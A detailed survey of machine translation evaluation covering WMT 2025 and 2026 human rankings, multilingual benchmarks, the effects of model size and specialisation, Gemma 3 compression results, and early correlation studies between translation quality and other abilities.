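Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best results overall in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues put it in the top cluster for 14 of the 16 language pairs, which matches their tables only if human translations are excluded. If they are included, Gemini was in the top cluster for 10 pairs. Gemini reasoned before answering, and the organisers say it is unclear how much this helped.

The table gives the main results in ESA points out of 100, except for the two language pairs marked MQM, where 0 is perfect. "Large open-weight" covers the models above 20 billion parameters that the organisers added. "Small" covers any system of up to 20 billion parameters, and most of these were tuned for translation. "Shy" is short for Shy-hunyuan-MT.

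| Pair | Top cluster | Rank of human translation | Best closed | Best large open-weight | Best small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | human | 1 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | Command A, 74.0 | IRB-MT, 51.9 |
| English–Bhojpuri | Gemini | 2–3 | Gemini, 94.9 | DeepSeek-V3, 77.3 | Algharb, 91.1 |
| English–Chinese | Algharb | 11–13 | Claude 4, 86.9 | DeepSeek-V3, 85.0 | Algharb, 88.4 |
| English–Czech | Gemini | 3–4 | Gemini, 88.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 85.1 | Shy, 87.1 |
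| English–Estonian | human | 1 | Gemini, 78.8 | EuroLLM-22B, 47.2 | Wenyiil, 72.6 |
| English–Icelandic | human | 1 | Gemini, 77.6 | TowerPlus-72B, 46.3 | Shy, 63.2 |
| English–Italian | Gemini, GemTrans, GPT-4.1, Shy | no human translation | Gemini, 79.4 | Command A, 73.2 | Shy, 78.7 |
| English–Japanese | human | 1 | Gemini, 85.8 | DeepSeek-V3, 79.3 | Algharb, 85.7 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | human, Shy, Gemini | 1–3 | Gemini, −2.7 | DeepSeek-V3, −3.8 | Shy, −2.5 |
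| English–Maasai | Gemini | 2 | Gemini, 9.8 | Llama 4 Maverick, 5.2 | Aya Expanse 8B, 6.0 |
| English–Russian | Gemini | 9–11 | Gemini, 83.4 | DeepSeek-V3, 73.6 | Shy, 80.2 |
| English–Serbian | Gemini | 6 | Gemini, 94.2 | DeepSeek-V3, 78.7 | Shy, 92.2 |
| English–Ukrainian | Gemini, Algharb, Wenyiil | 5–8 | Gemini, 90.3 | Llama 4 Maverick, 86.2 | Algharb, 90.0 |
| Czech–German | Gemini | 9–12 | Gemini, 90.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 88.1 | Shy, 87.2 |
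| Czech–Ukrainian | Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy | 4–6 | Gemini, 92.9 | DeepSeek-V3, 89.0 | Shy, 91.8 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | human | 1 | Gemini, −4.4 | DeepSeek-V3, −8.1 | Algharb, −5.8 |

The gap between closed and large open-weight models depends heavily on the language. It was about 2 points in English to Chinese and 3 in Czech to German, but 18 in Bhojpuri and more than 31 in both Estonian and Icelandic. The two largest gaps may be overstated because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were excluded from the human evaluation for both languages based on their automatic scores.

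Closed models also differed a lot from one another, so whether a model is closed is a poor predictor of how well it writes a less common language. Claude 4 scored 90.0 in Serbian, only 4 points behind Gemini, but 47.8 in Icelandic, 30 points behind. TowerPlus-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, did better than Claude 4 in Icelandic, scoring 57.4.

In 14 of the 16 language pairs, the best small system beat every large open-weight model in the human evaluation. Wenyiil, built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 72.6 in Estonian and shared third place with GPT-4.1. Training for translation can apparently make up for much of the effect of a model's small size, at least in languages its developers chose to work on. As with TranslateGemma, these results are not evidence of ability beyond translation in those languages.

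Shy-hunyuan-MT was the most successful constrained system. It won the constrained track in 10 language pairs and reached the top cluster of the overall ranking in three. The online services did worse. People judged ONLINE-B in six pairs, and it did best in Serbian, where it scored 90.6 and had a rank range of 3–4. The automatic selection eliminated the other two services in every pair.

### Changes in order between languages

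Algharb came first in English to Chinese and thirteenth in Czech to German. Command A came third in Egyptian Arabic, with the human translation included in the ranking, and sixteenth in English to Ukrainian. Rankings can exaggerate differences in score. The Ukrainian scores were close together, so Command A was only about 6 points behind the winner, while in Icelandic the third-placed system was 9 points behind the second.

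The most surprising results were for Egyptian Arabic. Annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had come first in the automatic ranking, 3.2 points, compared with 60.6 for Gemini and 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, when the task called for spoken Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT's low score probably reflects its choice of variety more than the quality of its Arabic.

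Training a model for translation can improve its results in some languages and worsen them in others. A version of Command A tuned for the contest beat the original by 6 points in Czech and by about 2 in both Italian and Ukrainian, but in Egyptian Arabic it scored 34.6, compared with 74.0 for the original.

Similarly, systems translating into Maasai often wrote Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. Gemini came first with a score of 9.8, and the professional human translation scored only 9.6. The organisers conclude that machine translation into Maasai is largely unusable. The human translation's low score suggests another problem, perhaps that the translator and annotators disagreed about how to write the language. Either way, Gemini's first place is not evidence that it can translate into Maasai.

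The top systems' scores also varied by domain, and were usually highest for fiction and lowest for speech. In Estonian the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. The organisers suggest that errors in the automatic transcripts made speech hard. Fiction may have looked easy because the organisers had not selected its most difficult passages, or because annotators who look for errors can give high marks to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

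### Where human translators ranked

In six of the 15 language pairs with a human translation, that translation reached the top cluster. The human version beat the best machine system by almost 10 points in Icelandic, 4 in Estonian and 3 in Japanese. But it ranked around tenth in Russian and in Czech to German, and behind ten machine systems in Chinese.

The ranking shows that one professional translation is an unreliable upper limit for a machine's score. It does not show that machines now translate into Chinese better than people do. Different partners paid for the human translations, and different agencies did the work, so quality varied between languages. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that these translations did not go through the checks that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would get. Annotators may simply prefer the style of machine output.

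### Disagreement among annotators

The annotators often disagreed. On segments that every annotator for a language scored, the average correlation between two annotators was 0.96 in Egyptian Arabic but 0.28 in Japanese, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.17 in Maasai. Annotators probably found it easy to agree in Arabic because most systems either wrote Egyptian Arabic or plainly did not. The leading Chinese translations were all fairly good, so scores could depend more on personal taste. The published figures list only one annotator each for English to Czech and Czech to German, so we cannot tell whether another annotator would have ranked the systems in the same order.

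*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's translation team, indicates how noisy individual scores are. Ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English out of 100, and the standard deviation of the scores for a single translation averaged 15.6 points. In the 2025 contest, each system got roughly 400 judgements per language pair. If these were independent and equally noisy, the standard error in a system's average from this noise alone would be about $15.6/\sqrt{400} = 0.8$ points. The real error is probably larger, because one strict annotator can score many segments, which means the judgements are not independent.

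The organisers checked Serbian more closely because some of the original annotations looked wrong. Annotators had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and the task required Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script segment as an error, but their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90 points.

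A researcher with translation experience then rescored nine of the translations on 40 documents. Gemini stayed first, clearly ahead of the human translation, while Claude 4 and ONLINE-B fell to about the level of UvA-MT, which the first annotators may have penalised too heavily for the alphabet it used. The researcher also marked especially idiomatic passages. GemTrans had the largest share of these, at 5.7% of its words compared with 4.2% for the human translation, but it also made many errors and had finished in the middle of the official ranking. The order below first place therefore depended on what the annotator was looking for.

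### The 2026 contest

WMT met in Budapest on 28 and 29 October 2026. In March, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) invited teams to translate up to 20 language pairs, and the organisers later raised the total to 23. New target languages included Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh, as well as three with very few speakers: Ladin and Ligurian, from northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Scandinavia.

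Every text now came with instructions. According to WMT (2026), these could specify a formal or informal tone, supply a glossary, require valid HTML or JSON, or require the system to keep features such as stretched words and internet slang. Ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error. This is closer to how people use language models, but it makes the score harder to interpret, because a model can lose points in Kazakh either for poor Kazakh or for breaking a formatting rule that it would also have broken in German.

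The method of judging changed too. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) introduces a version of ESA in which annotators evaluate several translations of the same text at once. There is some evidence that comparison helps. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) found that annotators agreed with each other more when they marked errors in two translations side by side than when they saw one at a time.

The organisers also planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones, instead of eliminating most with automatic scores. To make this affordable, they used dynamic sampling, in which the choice of translations to judge can change as results come in. Systems may then receive very different numbers of judgements. Comparing their plain averages can be misleading, since one system may have been judged on easier texts than another.

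The official results report is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme. The results below come instead from *In the Blind* (2026) by Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, who took part in the contest. They recalculated scores from the released human judgements for 16 of the 23 language pairs. These scores are not the official ranking, and the paper did not reproduce the official clusters. The 16 pairs do not include Ladin, Ligurian or Northern Sámi.

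The full release contains 102,060 judged items from 48 systems. Translations that people had written from scratch came first overall, but they existed in only six of the 16 language pairs, so their first place is less certain than it looks. The six strongest machine systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT. Kanojia and colleagues compared these six on shared segments and found them within about 3 points of each other, so there is little reason to call any one of them the winner.

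Several of the leading systems were more than a single model. The programme describes TRIVE as a translation agent and Wayfinder as an agentic ensemble, meaning it combines the output of several models or attempts. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) prints the prompts for another. The model translates the text and is then prompted to translate it again "to make it better", and a separate prompt is used to compare two candidates and pick one. A high rank for such a system is evidence about the whole procedure, and only indirectly about the underlying model's ability in the language.

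Kanojia and colleagues' own entry allows a rare human-judged comparison of closed and open-weight models from 2026. They had seven models translate each document, then used a metric and a language check to choose one version. On segments where the chosen version came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, their entry scored about the same as the six leaders. On segments where the chosen version came from one of five open-weight models, including TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT1.5, it scored 14 to 17 points below all six. Gemini itself scored 82.8 on the first group of segments and 82.5 on the second, so harder texts do not explain the difference.

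This is good evidence that those five models were behind, but they had at most 32 billion parameters, and the comparison included none of the largest open-weight models. The metric may also have selected translations that it overrated. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 may have been at a further disadvantage because they ran with their own fixed prompts, while annotators checked whether translations followed the contest's instructions.

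The rankings depended heavily on how scores were averaged. When every segment counted equally, Kanojia and colleagues' entry came thirteenth of 44 systems, and machine translations corrected by people came eighth. Weighting documents equally instead moved the entry down to twentieth and the corrected translations up to second. This second method gives much more weight to speech, because each spoken clip was a document with a single segment, while a software document could have up to 37.

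Scores from different languages are also hard to compare. The published differences imply that the six leading systems averaged about 82 points in Armenian, 81 or 82 in Kazakh, 77 in Belarusian and 69 in German. The systems are very unlikely to write better Armenian than German. The German figure comes from only 68 documents, the mix of texts was different, and German annotators may have been stricter. The contests can therefore show which system is better in Armenian, but not how much worse a system is in Armenian than in German.

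### Languages, directions and models outside the contests

Together, the human evaluations of 2025 and 2026 covered translation into 23 languages. The 2026 list has no language from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Anyone interested in Hausa or Nepali has to guess from results for other languages, and the Egyptian Arabic and Icelandic results show that such guesses can be badly wrong.

No judged direction in either year was into English. In 2026, 19 of the 23 pairs started from English, three from Czech and one from Chinese. The contests therefore test whether a system can write a less common language, and hardly ever whether it can understand one. Bafna and colleagues' experiments suggest that these are separate problems. A poor result in English to Northern Sámi would be little evidence that the same model couldn't summarise a Northern Sámi document in English.

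Companies also release models faster than people can evaluate them. By November 2026, *Hy-MT3* was reporting scores on the 2026 texts for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, successors to the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had judged a few months earlier. Those scores came from LLM judges, and one of the judges in the report's main metric, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also among the models being compared. The report left out translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, so its average for the 2026 contest excludes three of the languages most likely to show a model's limits.

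## Automatic benchmarks: open-weight and closed models of different sizes

Automatic scores cover far more languages than the 23 that people judged in the last two WMT contests. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, gives scores for translation between English and 1,560 other languages. Scores for that many languages can show how much a model's size matters when training text is plentiful and when it is scarce. However, nobody has checked the metrics in most of these languages.

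### Test sets from 55 languages to 1,560

WMT24++ has the narrowest language coverage of the widely used benchmarks. Its 55 targets include two varieties each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Portuguese and Swahili, so it covers 50 languages, nearly all of them official somewhere. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (2025) adds six varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland.

*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, starts from French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish instead of English. Speakers of these languages wrote 250 sentences each, forming short paragraphs in eight kinds of writing, including dialogue, instructions and social media comments. Starting from several major languages makes translators easier to find, since far more people speak both Guarani and Spanish than Guarani and English. By 2026 the set covered 275 languages.

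An early trial on BOUQuET compared three systems on translation from English into the seven original languages. CometKiwi ranked a small Llama model last, behind GPT-4o and NLLB-200, while MetricX ranked it first. Andrews and colleagues suspect that the metrics do not work well on writing as varied as BOUQuET's. If two learned metrics can disagree this much on translations into languages like French and Spanish, small score differences in less common languages are not very reliable.

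| Test | Languages | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24++ (Google) | English into 55 | Gemma 3 and TranslateGemma, three sizes each | MetricX, COMET22 |
| BOUQuET (Alastruey and colleagues) | English to and from 274 | open-weight, 1 to 120 billion parameters | mainly chrF++ |
| FLORES+ (Alastruey and colleagues) | English to and from about 200 | mostly the same | chrF++ |
| Gospel of John (Alastruey and colleagues) | English to and from 1,560 | mostly the same | chrF++ and learned metrics |
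| FLORES-200 (*Hy-MT3*) | 33 in every pair, 64 more with Chinese or English | open-weight and closed, some from late 2026 | two LLM-judge scores |

Meta's researchers group languages by how many translated documents, mostly single sentences, they could find for each. High-resource languages have more than 50 million and mid-resource ones more than a million. Low-resource languages have at least 40,000, about as many as a Bible and one other source provide. Very-low-resource ones have at least 1,000, and "zero-resource" ones have fewer.

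### Size within one family

The fairest way to measure the effect of size is to compare models from one family, because their developer, design and choice of training text are largely the same. These are Gemma 3's MetricX scores on WMT24++, where lower is better.

| English into | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.72 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| Hindi | 5.03 | 4.36 | 4.11 |
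| Tamil | 5.04 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Estonian | 14.78 | 8.89 | 6.40 |
| Icelandic | 19.22 | 12.16 | 8.31 |
| Zulu | 21.52 | 14.80 | 9.05 |
| Average of all 55 | 6.97 | 4.86 | 4.04 |

The largest model scored 1.1 points better than the smallest in German and 12.5 points better in Zulu. German had less room for improvement, but its proportional improvement was also smaller, at 40% compared with 58%. Most of the gain in German had come by 12 billion parameters, while Zulu was still improving quickly between 12 and 27 billion. Even so, the largest model's score in Zulu was much worse than the smallest model's in German. Google also trained the larger models on more text, so the table shows the combined effect of model size and amount of training text.

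Hindi and Tamil gained surprisingly little compared with Estonian. Gemma's training data may cover Indian languages well, or MetricX may be less sensitive to errors in them, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Meta's tests show a similar pattern in other families. The table gives chrF++ scores (higher is better) on BOUQuET for translation out of English. "Specialist" means a model trained mainly for translation.

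| Model | Kind | High | Low | Very low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | general | 52.7 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | general | 60.2 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | general | 59.2 | 20.2 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | general | 63.6 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 62.6 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| TranslateGemma 27B | specialist | 59.5 | 22.1 | 15.5 | 12.4 |
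| OMT-LLaMA 1B | specialist | 56.5 | 25.1 | 14.9 | 12.3 |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | specialist | 60.7 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| NLLB-200 3B | specialist | 62.9 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| Tower+ 72B | specialist | 58.9 | 15.2 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Hunyuan-MT 7B | specialist | 47.8 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 7.5 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model in high-resource languages and 10.6 points higher in low-resource ones, where the score nearly doubled. On FLORES+ the gains were 5.3 and 9.4 points. Size mattered less for translation into English, where the larger model gained 4.0 points on BOUQuET from high-resource languages and 5.8 from low-resource ones.

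The scores in the last column probably mean very little. Unrelated texts in the same alphabet share many short runs of letters, so a score of 10 to 14 may reflect no usable translation at all. For languages that NLLB-200 doesn't support, Meta's researchers had to ask for a related language instead, and the model still scored 13.2.

Size can also make a clear difference in a well-resourced language if the texts are hard, but an easy test set can miss most of that difference. Kocmi and colleagues report automatic scores on the difficult WMT25 texts for two sizes of Aya Expanse, an open-weight family from Cohere. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 78.9 in Czech and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 67.9.

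For the least common languages, better training can matter more than size. *TopXGen* (2025) includes BLEU scores for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Gemma 2 scored 4.33 with nine billion parameters and 6.93 with 27 billion. Gemma 3, the next generation, scored 11.29, also with 27 billion. NLLB-200, a translation-only model, scored 22.52 with only 3.3 billion.

Size is an even poorer guide when the models come from different developers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest Gemma 3. On the WMT24++ news texts in *OpenWHO*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 49.4 chrF++ in Zulu against Gemma's 44.0. But the two were within 0.3 points of each other in Serbian and Swahili, and Gemma was more than a point ahead in Tamil and Bulgarian.

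### Translation specialists and larger general models

TranslateGemma with 12 billion parameters beat the general-purpose Gemma 3 with 27 billion on MetricX in 53 of the 55 targets. The exceptions were Punjabi, where the scores were almost equal, and Zulu, where the larger model scored 9.05 and the smaller one 10.73 (lower is better).

Professional translators reached a different conclusion when Google had them mark errors in translations of WMT25 texts in ten directions. The larger Gemma 3 did better than the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma in seven directions and tied in Swahili. In Serbian, TranslateGemma had been a point ahead on MetricX, but the translators gave it 15.8 penalty points and Gemma 3 only 10.4. The human and automatic evaluations used different texts, which may explain part of the reversal. A likelier cause is that Google used a version of MetricX as one of the rewards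 in TranslateGemma's training, so the model learned to score well on MetricX as well as to translate. On COMET22, which Google did not use as a reward, TranslateGemma led by only 83.5 to 83.1.

When both models had 27 billion parameters, the translators preferred TranslateGemma, the translation specialist, to Gemma 3 in seven of ten directions. The clearest exception was Japanese to English, where TranslateGemma mistranslated more names. On BOUQuET, however, Gemma 3 was slightly ahead when translating out of English, with a chrF++ score of 28.9 to 28.5 over all languages. The specialist's results against Gemma 3 therefore range from a clear win to a narrow loss, depending on the test and the metric.

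Specialist training can help in languages it did not target, though perhaps only in larger models. Google generated no synthetic training translations for Azerbaijani when it trained TranslateGemma. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that TranslateGemma's three sizes, from smallest to largest, had xCOMET scores of 50.5, 87.6 and 92.7 out of 100 for English to Azerbaijani. Its scores for Arabic ranged only from 93.5 to 96.4. Training in other languages may not have improved the smallest model's Azerbaijani, or the larger Gemma 3 models may already have been better at Azerbaijani before the specialist training. Gemma 3's Azerbaijani scores would help distinguish between these explanations.

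Meta made OMT-LLaMA by training Llama 3 further on text and translations in more than 1,000 languages. On BOUQuET, the eight-billion-parameter version beat Llama 3 70B by 7.1 points in low-resource languages but by only 0.5 in high-resource ones. So extra training on a language can make up for a ninefold difference in size, at least when the general model was trained on little text in that language.

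Specialising in translation does not give a model an advantage in languages it was not trained on. Tower+, a 72-billion-parameter translation model trained on few languages, scored 58.9 on BOUQuET's high-resource languages, close to Llama 3 70B. On the low-resource languages it scored 15.2, while OMT-LLaMA, with one billion parameters, scored 25.1.

Tencent's models show the same effect with size held constant. Hy-MT2 covered 38 languages and Hy-MT3 covers 102. On 64 lower-resource languages paired with English, the seven-billion-parameter version's score rose from 38.8 to 90.4 out of 100 between Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3. On English paired with languages that Tencent was already testing, it rose only from 90.0 to 93.6. The scores on the 64 languages are evidence about what Tencent trained the new model on, and give little reason to expect a good result in a language outside the 102.

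Learned metrics often favour specialist models over general ones more than LLM judges do. *HardMTBench* (2026) reports both kinds of score for English-to-Chinese translation of WMT25 texts.

| Model | GEMBA (LLM judge) | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.05 | 62.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.66 | 66.79 |
| Hy-MT2 1.8B | 85.69 | 66.63 |
| Hy-MT2 7B | 87.61 | 73.39 |
| Hy-MT2 30B | 90.37 | 73.60 |

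A learned metric such as xCOMET is not enough on its own to show that a small specialist model has overtaken a leading closed one. A specialist with 1.8 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-5.5 on xCOMET but more than four points lower with the judge. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) likewise reports that a seven-billion-parameter specialist outscored Gemini 3.0 Pro on WMT25, with xCOMET scores of 0.616 and 0.551. In the 2026 contest, however, human judges placed translations from HY-MT1.5 and four other open-weight models well below the leaders.

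Large general models also keep an advantage on texts that require specialist knowledge. With reasoning switched off, Tencent's largest Hy-MT3 model scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max on a sample of everyday material, 91.3 to 90.9, but lower on difficult Chinese and English texts from specialised fields, 88.9 to 92.3. Tencent suggests that larger models have room to store more facts. The results fit that explanation, although Qwen3.8-Max differs from Hy-MT3 in many ways besides size.

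### Understanding a language and writing it

Meta's test on the Gospel of John shows how much the direction of translation matters in the least common languages. For translation into English, the researchers used MetricX to predict the score a person would give on a scale of 1 to 5. They set 2.5 as the level at which a translation usually conveys the main point. OMT-LLaMA reached that level from 440 languages and NLLB-200 from 221. Each model reached 3.5, a good standard, from only about 130 languages.

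When translating from English, every model from outside the project was roughly at chance beyond 300 to 400 languages, while OMT models stayed above chance in about 1,200. Bafna and colleagues found the same difference between understanding and writing, but they tested single words rather than connected text, and a far narrower range of languages.

Both figures make the OMT models look better than they are. Their training data included other books of the Bible, whose vocabulary and style resemble the test's. None of the metrics can measure whether a sentence in, say, a small Mexican language is grammatical, so a score above chance does not mean a translation is usable. Some of the other models may also have failed to recognise a language from its name alone, and an example or two in the prompt might have helped them.

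A smaller human evaluation on BOUQuET texts supports the main finding. Across its 18 directions from better-resourced into less-resourced languages, OMT-LLaMA averaged 2.99 out of 5 and the strongest alternative averaged 1.61. The difference was only about 0.6 points for translation out of less-resourced languages, where the main task is to understand the less-resourced language.

### Compressing Gemma 3

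Parameter count is only one measure of a model's size. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, and quantisation rounds it to fit in eight or four. Pruning removes parts of the network. In *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, Gowda, Gaido and colleagues compared both methods on Gemma 3 12B. The table gives CometKiwi scores, where higher is better.

| Version | Size (GiB) | Czech–German | English–Chinese | English–Egyptian Arabic |
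|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, uncompressed | 22.74 | 56.26 | 76.95 | 61.51 |
| 4-bit (Pare4Bit) | 7.07 | 56.75 | 76.44 | 60.14 |
| half of the feed-forward units pruned, 4-bit (Vicomtech) | 4.27 | 26.47 | 55.57 | 48.85 |
| the same, then retrained on translations | 4.27 | 44.33 | 58.04 | 58.30 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 4-bit (Pare4Bit) | 9.59 | 58.65 | 79.08 | 68.22 |

Rounding the weights to four bits cut the model file to less than a third of its size and barely changed the scores. Pruning half of the feed-forward units, which make up much of each layer, lowered the scores sharply, and retraining recovered only some of the loss. One team's pruned model, retrained for Chinese, scored 10.5 in Czech to German. A compressed Gemma 4 outscored the uncompressed Gemma 3 in all three translation directions at less than half its size, which again shows how much a newer generation can improve results.

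A four-bit version is a reasonable substitute for the original model in these directions. Whether that holds for Zulu or Icelandic is an open question. Gowda and colleagues tested no language with so little training text, and they used only metrics that work without a reference translation. Rounding could do more harm in a rare language if the model's knowledge of that language depends on small differences between parameters.

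### Models from late 2026

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* has the widest comparison of recent open-weight and closed models. Its average combines the two FLORES-200 tests, the 2026 WMT texts, and translation between Mandarin and five other languages, including Tibetan, Uyghur and Cantonese. All the models below reasoned before answering. TransRubric is Tencent's own scoring method, which uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and an older Qwen model as judges. The GEMBA scores come from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

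| Model | Access | TransRubric, average | GEMBA, average | GEMBA, 64 lower-resource languages with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open-weight | 94.09 | 82.68 | 89.37 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 92.13 | 82.77 | 89.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 92.08 | 82.96 | 88.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 91.84 | 83.25 | 90.83 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | open-weight | 91.45 | 82.56 | 89.53 |
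| Gemini 4 Argon | closed | 89.92 | 82.23 | 89.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 84.81 | 77.79 | 85.77 |

DeepSeek's model came first by two points when it was one of the judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and the top six were almost level. Neither order is a reliable ranking, but both suggest that the largest open-weight models now translate these texts about as well as the closed ones. In the 2025 contest, the open-weight models that people judged were far behind in Estonian and Icelandic. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, though, because people judged the 2025 translations, while Tencent's figures come from model judges and are averages over many languages.

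Size still made a large difference within Gemma 4. Without reasoning, the smallest version scored 84.9 on TransRubric and the largest 93.2 for translation between English and the better-tested languages. For the 64 lower-resource languages, the scores were 59.1 and 85.8.

The two methods give very different estimates of how much reasoning helps. For Gemma 4 31B on Mandarin and the five other languages, reasoning raised the TransRubric score from 50.7 to 73.1 but left the GEMBA score almost unchanged, going from 55.4 to 55.3.

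Tencent did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Qwen4-Max, and its figures for the models it did test are not independent, because it has a competing product. The announcements from the makers of these three models focus on things other than translation. A Korean summary of the Qwen4-Max launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), counts 16 published benchmark results, with Qwen4-Max first in four.

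When a developer publishes a "multilingual" score, it may come from a knowledge test, such as a multiple-choice exam in several languages, which requires little writing in those languages. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) tests the base model's multilingual knowledge with an exam benchmark called INCLUDE, and tests translation separately with FLORES-200 and WMT24++.

The company name on a translation result can also mislead, because one company's models can perform very differently. Qwen (2025) describes Qwen-MT, a separate translation service for 92 languages based on Qwen3. In Tencent's tests, the current fast version of Qwen-MT averaged 67.0 on TransRubric, while the general-purpose Qwen3.8-Max averaged 88.0 without reasoning.

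### Why the gap between open-weight and closed models is hard to interpret

"Closed" describes how a company distributes a model, which can change from one version to the next. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company withheld those of Qwen4-Max. If Qwen4-Max translates better, the cause will be its new design or training, not the decision to withhold its weights.

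Alibaba's disclosure of the size is unusual. The WMT25 organisers could list no parameter count for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or Claude 4. A closed model that beats an open-weight one by five points may be better trained or may be ten times larger, and outsiders cannot tell which. They usually cannot check how much Hausa a model was trained on either, or whether the training data included the test set. Many developers of open-weight models also keep their training data secret, so downloading the parameters reveals a model's size but not what it was trained on.

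Outsiders also test a closed model as a service, which may include more than the model.

- The company can add its own instructions before the user's. A hidden instruction to be helpful and explain things could add commentary to a translation and lower its score.
- It can replace the model behind an unchanged name. A researcher who repeats the test months later may get different scores and be unable to tell whether the model changed or the first result was partly luck.
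- It can serve the model at lower precision to save money. Gowda and colleagues' results suggest that this costs little in major languages. The same uncertainty applies to an open-weight model that a researcher rents from a hosting company instead of running it directly.
- It can block some requests. News and fiction contain violence, and a refusal is not a translation.

Even rare refusals can change a ranking, because Tencent scores an empty translation as 0. If a model returns nothing for 2% of passages and averages 92 on the rest, its overall score is 0.98 × 92, or about 90.2. That drop is larger than the gaps between several neighbouring models in Tencent's table, and it is unrelated to the model's ability in the language. A separate count of refusals and empty answers would show when they had lowered a score.

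Testers' choices of reasoning settings also affect the comparison. Tencent ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon only with reasoning, and its own models only without it. Meta kept GPT-OSS at low reasoning effort because the model otherwise sometimes got stuck in endless chains of thought. Kimi K3.1 Pro's average TransRubric score was 92.1 with reasoning and 86.0 without, so this setting alone could put the open-weight model level with GPT-6.1 Sol or six points behind it.

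## Correlation studies: does translation quality predict other abilities?

In languages that have both translation scores and tests of reading, reasoning or knowledge, researchers can check whether the two kinds of score rise and fall together. If they do, a translation score could stand in for the tests that most languages lack.

Issaka and colleagues looked for a link between translation quality and other abilities by comparing languages within one model at a time, while Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared models. Both report correlations above 0.9, but the two figures measure quite different things.

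### Comparing languages within one model

Issaka and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, ten of them from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each model translated sentences from FLORES-200, NTREX-128 and WMT24++ out of English, using the same short zero-shot prompt. The researchers scored the translations with seven metrics, including BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and SSA-COMET, a learned metric for African languages. They also tested the models on nine benchmarks of other abilities, seven of which only require choosing between given answers.

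For each model, the researchers paired each language's translation score with its benchmark score and measured how closely the two were related across the languages that both tests covered. Their main measure, Pearson's *r*, is 1 if the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.

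The main results are for Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Over the nine benchmarks and three test sets, the median correlation was 0.91 for xCOMET, 0.89 for MetricX, 0.79 for BLEU and 0.63 for chrF++. The fairly strong correlation for BLEU suggests that the link is not only an artefact of learned metrics.

| Benchmark | Task | Languages | *r* with xCOMET on FLORES-200 | Median *r*, all metrics and test sets |
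|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | answer questions about a passage | 115 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| INCLUDE | answer exam questions written in each language | 44 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA | avoid common false beliefs | 31 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
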